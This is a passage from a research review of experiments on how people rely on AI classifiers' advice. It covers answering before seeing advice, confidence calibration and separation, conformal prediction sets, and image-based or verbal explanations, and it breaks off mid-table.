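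The last experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a first answer. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with the AI's verdict on screen from the start, and 40 on which they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The results for the two conditions with advice are below, as shares of all answers.

| | Verdict always on screen | Verdict only after a disagreement |
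| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake before seeing any advice | Unknown | 1.92% |
| All wrong answers | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People who answered first were right on 93.17% of the pairs. This was slightly more than the AI, but not significantly more than with the verdict always on screen. Kokje and colleagues also report significantly less over-reliance when people answered first (0.90% against 2.12%).

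But the 2.12% includes people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway, while the 0.90% leaves them out. Adding them back to the 0.90% gives 2.82%, so people agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they answered first. They agreed with it on 38% of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 28% when its verdict was always on screen.

The first answers can also be used to roughly estimate how much of this agreement the AI caused. On the pairs the AI got wrong, about 26% of first answers matched its mistake before people saw its verdict. Wrong advice therefore misled people on about 12% of these pairs when it contradicted an answer they had already given, and on perhaps 3% when it was shown from the start. The 3% is very uncertain because each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition, but there is no sign here that answering first protected people.

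Kokje and colleagues found that accuracy on these pairs was significantly higher with the verdict always on screen. They attribute this to mistakes that matched the AI's and so never triggered a warning. But people would presumably have been inclined to make many of the same mistakes with the verdict on screen, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Their conclusion that people are more reluctant to take advice once they have decided has a similar problem. After a disagreement, participants switched to right advice 59% of the time (RAIR) and kept a right answer against wrong advice 84% of the time (RSR). When the verdict was always on screen, participants agreed with right advice about 94% of the time, but that figure includes all the easy pairs on which they and the AI would have agreed anyway. If those pairs are counted in both conditions, participants who answered first agreed with right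 advice 96% of the time.

The confidence ratings give some better evidence of reluctance. People were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake, but they were no more confident when they accepted right advice than when they made a mistake. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that delaying advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The on-demand experiment is consistent with the increase in under-reliance, since people missed right advice that they hadn't asked for. The experiment with first answers supports neither effect once both conditions are counted the same way.

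First answers also help check claims from concurrent experiments. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found in a companion study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, that people did significantly worse on face pairs when the AI's verdict was wrong than when it was right, and concluded that they often failed to dismiss wrong verdicts. Some of that gap would exist without any advice. In the experiment with first answers, people were initially right on 89% of the pairs that the AI got right and only 74% of those it got wrong.

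### When the two designs agree

Accuracy on the noisy pictures was nearly the same in the two designs. Participants with classifiers A, B and C got 57%, 62% and 68% right in the concurrent experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential one. Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence of a difference, but each experiment had only 20 or 25 people per classifier, so they could have missed a small one.

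Asking for a first answer can reveal a loss of accuracy after people see the AI's advice, even if it doesn't clearly prevent that loss. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people judge three criminal cases from written testimony, with a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last one. People who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict were right 66% of the time, but their accuracy fell 23 points, to 43%, when they then had to confirm or change the verdict. Those who saw the verdict first were right 34% of the time when they confirmed or changed it, which was not significantly lower than 43%.

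The switch rate would have missed much of this loss. Of the 74 people who answered first, only 10 ended up endorsing the AI's wrong verdict. Another 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, a middle option that a task with only two classes doesn't have. That answer counted as wrong because the testimony clearly pointed one way.

Other experiments have favoured the sequential design. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Those who answered both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing ingredients to replace in a meal followed wrong advice less if they had answered first. Tejeda and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding no difference in overall performance. These findings can both be true if people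 who answer first also follow correct advice less. Steyvers and Kumar describe the evidence on accuracy as mixed.

The two designs therefore seem most likely to agree on overall accuracy, because accuracy gained when the advice is wrong can cancel accuracy lost when it is right. Agreement on reliance itself, which Tejeda and colleagues found, is more plausible when people would think for themselves without being asked for a first answer. Their participants could recognise the objects, rated their confidence in both designs, and had nearly 200 trials with feedback to learn when to follow the AI. There is less reason to expect agreement with unfamiliar classes, a dozen trials and no feedback, because being asked for a first answer may then be the only reason people study the picture.

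Researchers can also collect the unaided answers in an earlier session, as in *Interacting with fallible AI*, instead of just before the advice appears. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so some apparent switches would have happened without any advice. A control group that classified the pictures twice without AI would show how often this happens.

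## What happens when the AI shows its confidence or several possible classes?

In the noisy-picture experiments, people were most likely to adopt the AI's answer when the AI was confident and they were unsure. That is sensible only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right. Even if it does, its confidence may not help people spot a particular mistake.

### Calibration and separation

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Image classifiers give each class a score, and the scores add up to 100%. But Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this calculation does not ensure the scores are calibrated.

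Separation is the extent to which an AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call it metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 if confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

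The three made-up AIs below each label 100 sparrow photographs as one of two species, and each is right on 80.

| AI | Stated confidence | Right labels | Calibrated? | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 80% on all 100 | 80 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Graded | 98% on 50, 62% on 50 | 49 and 31 | Yes | 0.78 |
| Timid | 60% on 80, 55% on 20 | 80 and 0 | No | 1.00 |

The constant AI's confidence is calibrated but doesn't separate correct labels from incorrect ones, so it gives a participant no reason to treat one label differently from another. With the graded AI, she could accept the 50 confident labels and concentrate on the rest. The timid AI's confidence is poorly calibrated, but a participant given feedback might notice that every label with 55% confidence was wrong. She could then choose the other species whenever she saw 55% and get all 100 right.

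Li and Steyvers note that researchers can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but improving separation usually requires changing the model or its training. Replacing 60% with 100% and 55% with 0% would fix the timid AI. No rescaling could help the constant AI, because all its labels have the same confidence.

### Showing confidence on noisy pictures

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) used the same noisy pictures to test whether showing confidence helps. Its 135 participants each classified 192 pictures. They classified each picture before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the right class. For 66 of them, the usual shaded grid showed the AI's confidence in each class. The other 69 saw only the AI's top class, always in the same shade. Each participant worked with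 classifier A (worse than people), B (about equal) or C (better).

| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| C | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects on accuracy are small. If people were right 60% of the time without the shading, 23% lower odds of being right would reduce that to about 54%, and 14% higher odds would raise it to about 63%.

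Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that classifier A's confidence misled people because it was the worst calibrated of the three. That is plausible, since this version of A had no training on noisy pictures. But A was also the least accurate, so the experiment can't show whether poor calibration or low accuracy was responsible.

The shaded grid also showed the AI's second and third choices, which the single label did not. Participants who changed their answers may have moved to one of these. The researchers counted any change of answer, so their measure isn't the switch rate defined earlier. The regressions they describe adjust for the noise in the picture but not for differences between participants. With only 20 to 24 people for each combination of classifier and display, a few unusually able participants could account for part of a small difference.

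### Equal accuracy, different separation

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of separation alone by comparing equally accurate AIs. Instead of photographs, 110 participants each watched 100 three-second animations of moving red, blue, yellow and green dots and named the most common colour, which had 150 dots to the others' 100. They answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. They saw the correct colour after every trial.

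Each participant used one of five AIs. Four of them were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones (measured by AUC). The fifth was right only 55% of the time, about as often as unaided people, but its confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly.

| AI's accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal person |
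| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column applies a formula from the same paper to each group's unaided accuracy. An ideal person follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than she has herself. There is therefore a switch point, a level of AI confidence below which she keeps her own answer. Let $\theta$ be the AI's accuracy and $c$ her own. If a share $u$ of the AI's right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong answers fall below the switch point, then

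$$\text{Accuracy} = \theta(1-u) + c\,[\theta u + (1-\theta)w]$$

The first term covers the right answers she takes from the AI, and the second covers her own right answers when she ignores it. Li and Steyvers assume that, after a standard transformation, confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. For the 55% AI, this makes $u$ about 5% and $w$ about 95%. In 100 trials, she would take about 52 right answers from the AI and supply about 26 of her own, for a total of 78.

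This version of the formula treats the person as equally sure on every trial. Someone who knows which of her answers are less reliable could do better, which may be how the group with an AUC of 0.50 slightly exceeded the ideal.

Among the 66% AIs, better separation led to significantly higher final accuracy and made complementary performance more likely. People with the 55% AI also did significantly better than those with any of the first three, so a less accurate AI can be a better adviser.

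These participants had 100 trials with feedback in which to learn how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy. The people in the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues saw only ten photographs and got no feedback, so they would have had little chance to learn this. Separation also does not help someone who is almost never right on her own, because she should follow the AI however unsure it is. A novice choosing among dozens of unfamiliar species without reference images would be close to this position.

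### When confidence points the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared well-calibrated with miscalibrated AI confidence. Each of the 184 participants solved logic puzzles with both kinds. Accuracy rose by 20% with well-calibrated confidence but by only 2% with miscalibrated confidence, an increase that could be due to chance.

People tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong, and to reject correct advice when the AI's confidence was low. High confidence in wrong advice would therefore lower RSR, and low confidence in correct advice would lower RAIR. Some of the difference between 20% and 2% probably comes from how well the AI's confidence separates correct advice from wrong advice, rather than from calibration. An AI that is often sure when it is wrong and unsure when it is right has a low AUC, so its confidence is a poor guide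 to which advice to accept.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built this distinction into their experiment. Their 272 participants read a table of personal details and judged whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Those with an AI saw 40 predictions, 8 of them wrong. The researchers chose the wrong predictions so that the AI's confidence was below its overall accuracy of 80% on four and misleadingly high on the other four. A participant who ignored the confidence score would be equally likely to follow either kind of wrong advice, so comparing how often participants followed each kind shows whether they used the score.

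Behzad and colleagues report that people were better at telling when to trust the AI if they saw its confidence. Another group saw how often the AI had been right about similar people, which seemed to help slightly more.

### From a ranked list to a prediction set

Low confidence may lead a participant to reject the AI's label, but she still has to find the right one, so some researchers show several of the AI's candidates. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people saw 32 pictures of plants and animals, each with six labels ranked by the AI. About half the participants also saw a probability and a coloured bar next to each label. This group got 57% right, compared with 52% for the others.

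The AI's first label was right for 59% of the pictures, so both groups would have scored higher by always choosing it. Scores varied less among people who saw probabilities (a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 9), as they would if more people were choosing the first label. The probabilities may therefore have made people more willing to follow the AI without improving their judgement.

The list did contain more information than the first label alone, since the right answer was among the AI's own five suggestions for 27 of the 32 pictures. But five suggestions are too many for an obvious picture and may be too few for a difficult one. A prediction set is a list whose length can vary from picture to picture. Conformal prediction is a method of building such sets so that they include the right class at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The basic procedure has four steps:

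1. Choose the coverage, say 90%, and collect labelled pictures that the AI did not train on, say 99 sparrow photographs.
2. For each photograph, subtract the probability that the AI gives to the right species from 1. The result is high when the AI gives the right species little chance.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and find the threshold. With $n$ photographs and an error rate of $\alpha$, it is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th of the 99 scores.
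4. For a new photograph, calculate a score for every species in the same way, and list each species whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.85, so that the AI lists every species with a probability of at least 15%. For a blurry photograph, it gives Savannah sparrow 48%, Le Conte's 27%, Nelson's 16%, song sparrow 6% and all other species a combined 3%. The set is Savannah, Le Conte's and Nelson's. For a clear photograph, it gives Savannah 94%, so the set contains only Savannah.

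The method works if the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. The score for the new bird's true species is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

This guarantee holds only on average, but Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers misread it as applying to each individual set. If 80 photographs are clear and 20 are blurry, the sets could include the right species for 78 of the clear ones and only 12 of the blurry ones, and the coverage would still be 90%. A participant looking at a blurry bird would then have a 60% chance that the right species was listed. She also can't tell from an unranked set which species is most likely, so Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way to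 use one.

Coverage, like calibration, describes how often the advice is right on average. Differences in set size can help people tell more reliable advice from less reliable advice. An AI that always lists its top three species may have excellent coverage, but its lists all look equally reliable.

### Do people choose better from a set?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of list in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. In their picture task, people saw a photo of an everyday object from an odd angle for 0.22 seconds, then chose among 20 classes. Of three groups of 50 people, one had no help, one saw the AI's top three classes, and one saw conformal sets, which averaged 1.68 classes. Both kinds of list included the right class about 94% to 95% of the time, and participants knew the approximate rate.

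People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with three classes (p = .01) and people with no help. Three classes were not significantly better than no help. Even the unaided group was more accurate than the AI's first choice, which was right 83% of the time, so people with conformal sets achieved complementary performance. People also did better with conformal sets than with three classes in two text tasks, identifying the emotion in an online comment and identifying the type of thing a name referred to. In those tasks, however, the AI alone did better than any group of people.

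Cresswell and colleagues attribute the advantage of conformal sets to both their smaller size and the information in their varying size. The comparison also favoured conformal sets because the researchers hid the order of the AI's preferences. People given three classes never knew which was the AI's first choice, but people given conformal sets knew it whenever the set contained only one class, and the sets helped most on these pictures. A ranked list of three classes, or a single label with its confidence, would have been a harder test.

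Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Each person saw one of four displays: no advice, the AI's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set. The top label and top ten came with probabilities, while the conformal sets listed labels in order of confidence without giving probabilities. Participants could point at any label to see a reference image for it.

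Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set, so the format of the advice made little difference on average. It mattered more for some kinds of photograph. On hard but undamaged photographs with relatively small sets (8 labels on average), people were right 74% of the time with a set, 65% with ten labels and 56% with one, although the margins of error overlap. On easy photographs to which the researchers had added blur, snow or frost, the order was reversed, and people were right 80% of the time with a set, 86% with ten labels and 90% with one.

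The next table covers the hard photographs with added blur, snow or frost.

| Display | Right label shown, smaller sets | People right, smaller sets | Right label shown, larger sets | People right, larger sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The smaller sets had 30 labels on average and the larger ones 91. With the larger sets, people were no more accurate than without advice, even though those sets nearly always included the right label. On the same pictures, showing the top ten labels lowered accuracy from 52% to 30%, apparently because people kept choosing from a list that usually lacked the answer.

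Each half of the table is based on ten photographs. Unaided people did twice as well on the photographs with larger sets, so the two groups of photographs differed in more than set size. Blur and snow also broke the assumption that new pictures resemble the old ones, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied. The sets had to be very long to keep 90% coverage on these photographs.

Some later work on prediction sets uses simulated people. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) applies sets to plant and wildlife photographs and models two extreme users. An expert always recognises the right species if it is listed, while a guesser picks from the list at random. Given the set of Savannah, Le Conte's and Nelson's sparrows, the expert would be right if any of the three was correct, and the guesser would have at most a one-in-three chance. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity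 with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses recorded human labels to simulate several people choosing from the same set. Such simulations help in designing sets, but they rely on assumptions about how people respond to them.

### Choosing inside or outside the set

When the AI gives a single label, a participant either follows it or doesn't. When it gives a set of possible classes, she decides both whether to choose from the set and which class to pick. Over-reliance and under-reliance concern only the first decision.

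| Right class | Person's answer | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the set | The right class | Appropriate reliance |
| In the set | Another class in the set | Reliance on the set, but a wrong choice from it |
| In the set | A class outside it | Under-reliance |
| Not in the set | A class in the set | Over-reliance |
| Not in the set | A class outside it | Appropriate rejection, even if the answer is wrong |

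The case in the second row has no equivalent when the AI gives a single label, and it can be very common. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, when people mislabelled an undamaged photograph, the right label was on their list 60% of the time if they had a conformal set and 80% of the time if they had ten labels. Most of these participants chose all their answers to undamaged photographs from the list, so few of these mistakes can have come from rejecting it. They had trouble choosing from the list, and persuading them to rely on it more would not have helped.

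Cresswell and colleagues measure reliance by the adoption rate, the share of answers that fall inside the set. In the picture task, it was 95% for conformal sets and 97% for lists of three, against a stated coverage of 94%. Because the rate for conformal sets was closer to the coverage, they suggest that people given those sets may have had a better sense of when to trust them. But matching rates are weak evidence of good judgement. Out of 100 pictures, someone could reject 6 sets that contain the right answer and choose from the 6 that don't, and her adoption rate would still be 94%. Someone who can't tell which sets are wrong would usually do best to choose from the set every time.

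The adoption rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate for single labels, since many people would have chosen a class in the set without seeing the set, especially if it is long. A sequential design solves this problem by showing whether the person's first answer was already in the set. Researchers could then calculate a version of RSR from the trials where the first answer was right and the set excluded it. There would be very few such trials, because with 94% coverage only about 6 sets in 100 lack the right class, and the person might have recognised only 3 or 4 of those pictures unaided.

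Some systems don't let people choose whether to rely on the AI's set of possible classes. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people classify noisy pictures of everyday objects. People were more accurate when they had to answer from the set than when the researchers encouraged them to use it but let them choose another class.

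One would expect this if people are poor at noticing when the right class is missing from the set. Suppose a participant with the lenient version chooses a class outside the set on 10 pictures. On 3 of these, the right class is missing from the set, and she finds it twice. On the other 7, the right class is in the set, and she would have picked it 5 times if she had kept to the set. Choosing outside the set therefore gains her 2 right answers and loses her 5.

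With the strict version, the designer has to choose the coverage carefully. High coverage produces long sets, which are hard to choose from, while low coverage leaves the right class out of more sets, making a right answer impossible. Suppose that when the set includes the right class, a participant picks it 80% of the time at 99% coverage, 88% of the time at 95% coverage and 95% of the time at 80% coverage. Her overall accuracy will be about 79%, 84% and 76%, respectively. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best coverage using people's actual answers. To make the search faster, they assume that anyone who finds the right class in a long set would also find it in a shorter one that still included it.

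Even the most accurate strict system can lead a person to a wrong answer when she would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). Under a similar assumption, it happens only when a person would have given the right answer unaided and the set excludes that answer, so researchers can estimate its frequency from unaided answers. The assumption is impossible to verify, because nobody can answer the same question for the first time both with and without the set. Using human answers from two studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm, so a designer who wants to reduce this harm may have to accept more wrong answers overall.

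## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation could show a participant what is wrong with an AI's label, while the AI's confidence may show only that the label is doubtful. If she saw that the AI had labeled a bird a Le Conte's sparrow because of a twig across its chest, she would know to ignore the label. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed many ways of showing why a model gave an answer, partly in the hope that people would catch more of its mistakes. In image-classification tasks, explanations have seldom had this effect, and some have made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

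### Highlights, similar images and descriptions

Highlighting marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the AI's answer. Casolin and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on game theory, to estimate how much each pixel contributed. If the chest is highlighted, participants know where to look, but not whether the AI saw the chest as striped or plain.

Similar images are the pictures in the AI's training data that it rates as most like the new one. Verbal descriptions list visible features. For example, one model described a magnolia warbler as having a yellow belly, black stripes on its breast and a grey head.

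Similar images are easy to confuse with reference images, because both are photographs of birds shown beside the one to be classified. The researcher chooses the reference images, which are correctly labeled and stay the same whatever the AI answers. The AI's own calculations determine the similar images, which had no labels in the two bird experiments below. Suppose the AI mistakes a Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's. The reference images can reveal the mistake, but the similar images will probably be the Le Conte's sparrows that most resemble this bird, which makes the wrong label seem more plausible.

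### Four displays and twelve birds

Casolin and colleagues compared these displays with 274 people: 133 psychology students, 95 online workers and 46 people recruited in person at a university. One group saw only the AI's label. The others also saw highlights on the photograph, two similar images, or two similar images with highlights on them. Everyone did the same 12-bird task with reference images, and the AI was right about seven of the birds.

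| Explanation | Right before advice | Right after advice | RAIR | RSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar images | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The four groups differed significantly on both reliance scores (p = .007 for RAIR and .008 for RSR). The researchers then compared specific groups, mostly pooling the two that saw similar images. People in the pooled group kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation, by between 1 and 25 percentage points, and took more right advice than people who saw only highlights, by between 0.3 and 33 points. But no kind of explanation was significantly better than the label alone on either score, and adding highlights to the similar images made no significant difference.

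Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives a $d'$ of roughly 1.0 with no explanation, 0.5 with highlights, 0.8 with similar images and 0.6 with both. The criterion is roughly 0.7 for the first two groups, 0.4 with similar images and 0.3 with both. So people who saw similar images were more willing to follow the AI, but there is no sign that they judged its advice any better.

These differences hardly affected accuracy. A typical participant saw about three birds that only the AI got right and about three that only the participant got right. Compared with the bare label, the combined display therefore led to roughly 0.3 more mistakes corrected and 0.5 more correct answers abandoned per 12 birds. All four groups still scored above the AI's 58%.

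Casolin and colleagues also divided people by whether their first answers were less accurate than the AI's. Those who were less accurate improved in every group, as one would expect. Among the rest, only people who saw no explanation improved, and the evidence for that is weak (a 90% confidence interval of 0.2 to 10 points). The differences in reliance between highlights and similar images also appeared only among these more accurate participants, and the evidence was again weak. The more accurate participants may have studied the explanations more closely, or the less accurate ones may have had too few right answers to lose for a difference to show.

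The advice raised accuracy more on clear photographs than on poor ones. On the poor ones, stronger participants' accuracy fell with every kind of explanation and rose with advice alone, while weaker participants gained most from explanations that showed similar images, but none of these differences was significant. The stronger participants' RAIR and RSR were both higher on poor photographs, even though their accuracy gained less there. This is possible because the gain also depends on how many of those photographs the AI got right, and there were only 12 in all.

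### Predicting the AI's answer

In a second task, the same people saw four new birds and tried to predict what the AI would call each one. The AI was right on two and wrong on two. One right answer and one wrong answer came with a poor explanation, in which only one of the two similar images showed the species the AI had named.

When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw similar images predicted the AI's answer 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlights. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, they predicted its answer 29 percentage points less often. Each figure comes from a single photograph, so either difference could be due to an unusual bird.

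Still, the result casts doubt on a common assumption in XAI that people who understand a model better will rely on it more appropriately. Similar images helped people work out what the AI would answer when it was wrong, but people who saw them were also more likely to accept wrong answers. Casolin and colleagues point out that participants may have known what the AI was predicting without knowing why. Someone who recognises two Le Conte's sparrows in the similar images can guess that the AI will answer Le Conte's without learning anything about whether the bird in the photograph is one.

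### Explanations that don't match the advice

For *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Katelyn Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people, many of them through birding and conservation groups. They used a short quiz to separate 83 bird experts, who averaged 84%, from 53 novices, who averaged 39%. Everyone classified 12 birds before and after advice from an AI that was right on six. About half saw three similar images with each of the AI's answers, and the rest saw a verbal description. The researchers deliberately varied whether these explanations matched the AI's answer, but nearly all did, even when the answer was wrong.

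The explanation matched the AI's answer for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. A description matched if it was true of the species the AI had named, and similar images matched if all three showed that species. In explanations that didn't match, the description contained an error or at least two of the images showed other species. In one case the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler, but the images showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. Because matching depended on the AI's answer and not the true species, a matching explanation of a wrong answer gave good support for that answer.

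| Group | Right before advice | Right after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices, similar images | 8% | 43% |
| Novices, descriptions | 6% | 46% |
| Experts, similar images | 46% | 55% |
| Experts, descriptions | 48% | 57% |

The first column is calculated from the published gains. Novices could identify almost nothing alone and came close to copying the AI, which was right half the time. Experts' final accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's.

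Mismatched images made people more likely to reject right advice. Novices' RAIR was 26 points lower with mismatched images than with matching ones (p = .01), and experts' was 16 points lower, though that difference could be chance (p = .10). When the advice was wrong, mismatched images helped experts, who kept 57% of their initially correct answers. They kept only 29% with matching images, which in these cases were three pictures of the wrong bird species (p < .001).

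The descriptions had much less effect. Whether they matched changed novices' RAIR by 3 points and experts' RSR by 9 points, and neither difference was significant. Novices' final accuracy was 43% with mismatched descriptions and 49% with matching ones, compared with 37% and 49% for similar images.

Morrison and colleagues had no group that saw the label alone, so they can't say whether either kind of explanation was better or worse than none. They also can't say much about whether novices resist wrong advice, because the novices gave only about 46 right first answers in 636 attempts, and only some of those count towards RSR. A mismatched explanation could also reveal the right answer. When the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, all three similar images showed Tennessee warblers. Some of the experts' better performance with mismatched images may come from cases like this,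 where the images were in effect better advice than the label.

In the later paper *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) appear to have reanalysed the same 136 people's answers rather than run a replication, since the group sizes and scores are identical. They suggest that people easily see a mismatch between pictures but can miss an error in a sentence. People who said they preferred to think in words seemed to resist wrong advice better with descriptions, and those who preferred pictures seemed to do so with images, but the evidence for this is weak (p = .081).

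Knowing the subject only partly protects people from wrong advice in other tasks too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people about 76%. The gap remained significant when the AI highlighted parts of the material, but not when it gave only its reasoning.

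### Assertive and hedged wording

Morrison and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Some used "definitely" or "clearly", others used "might be" or "appears to be", and the rest used neither. The wording had no detectable effect on RAIR or RSR with either kind of explanation.

This doesn't show that people ignore tone. Each participant saw only one explanation in each tone for each combination of right or wrong advice and matching or mismatched explanation, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The tone was also unrelated to whether the AI was right, so it made sense to disregard it. Asked afterwards when they would want assertive wording, 31 of the 136 participants said it should depend on the AI's confidence. The study didn't test an AI that hedged only when it was unsure.

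### A sign of competence, or a cheaper way to check?

One account of these results is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without looking closely at its content. If so, any explanation should make them follow the AI's advice more, whether the advice is right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit. An explanation that doesn't make checking easier gives them no reason to behave differently. If the task is laborious and the explanation shortens it a lot, more people will check, and over-reliance will fall.

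One study tested this with mazes in which participants had to pick the correct exit from four. The AI was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only its answer, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Another 170 people got the route as written directions (such as "left, up, right"), which are tedious to trace. They over-relied about as much as people who saw no explanation, and more than people who saw the highlighted route in the 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 mazes.

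The written directions are a problem for the competence account because they were explanations but didn't make people more willing to follow wrong answers. The bird experiments are also a problem. In Casolin and colleagues' study, people who saw highlights followed right advice slightly less often than people who saw none, although under this account the highlights should have impressed them. And if only the presence of an explanation mattered, experts would not have kept twice as many right answers with mismatched images as with matching ones. The account fits the results for verbal descriptions better, since errors in the content made little difference, but people who ignored the descriptions would have behaved the same way.

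The cost-benefit account explains why highlights might not help with birds. People who know which pixels mattered still have to compare the bird with the reference images. The account can also explain why mismatched pictures affected people more than faulty sentences, since noticing three different birds in a row takes no effort. But it doesn't explain why similar images lowered RSR in Casolin and colleagues' experiment. Under this account, the images should have helped people catch more mistakes if they made checking easier, and had no effect otherwise.

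I think the difference arises because an explanation that is easy to check helps only if checking it can reveal the AI's mistake. A route that crosses a wall proves that the AI is wrong, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with one. Two photographs of Le Conte's sparrows contain no such proof when the bird is really a Savannah sparrow. A participant can examine them carefully, see that they look like the bird in front of her, and become more confident in the wrong label.

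On this reading, people in the bird experiments did look at the similar images, but only to check whether they fitted the label. That would lead them to accept wrong labels when the images matched and reject right labels when they didn't, which is what Morrison and colleagues found. Checking for a match can be sensible. Suppose an AI labels 100 birds and gets 80 right, and that its similar images all match its label for 72 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Labels with matching images would be right 88% of the time and the others only 44% of the time, so a mismatch would be a good reason for doubt. Morrison and colleagues removed this clue by making matches equally common for right and wrong advice. It might well be present with a real AI, because similar images from several species suggest that the bird is hard for the AI to classify, but its usefulness would have to be measured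 for each model.

Names on the similar images might help too. Casolin and colleagues left them off so that the images would carry no more information than the highlights. They describe an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which people were more accurate when shown similar examples with both the true label and the AI's label than when shown highlighted features. With both labels, a participant can see whether the AI tends to get pictures like this one wrong. But Chen and colleagues also had people think aloud, which may have made them examine the examples more carefully.

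### Newer explanations in words

The explanations in the bird studies came from models that are now old, and one might hope that a modern language model would write more useful ones. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, some participants saw GPT-5.1's short reasons for its verdicts. Comparing everyone who saw reasons with everyone who didn't:

| | No reasons | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
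| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

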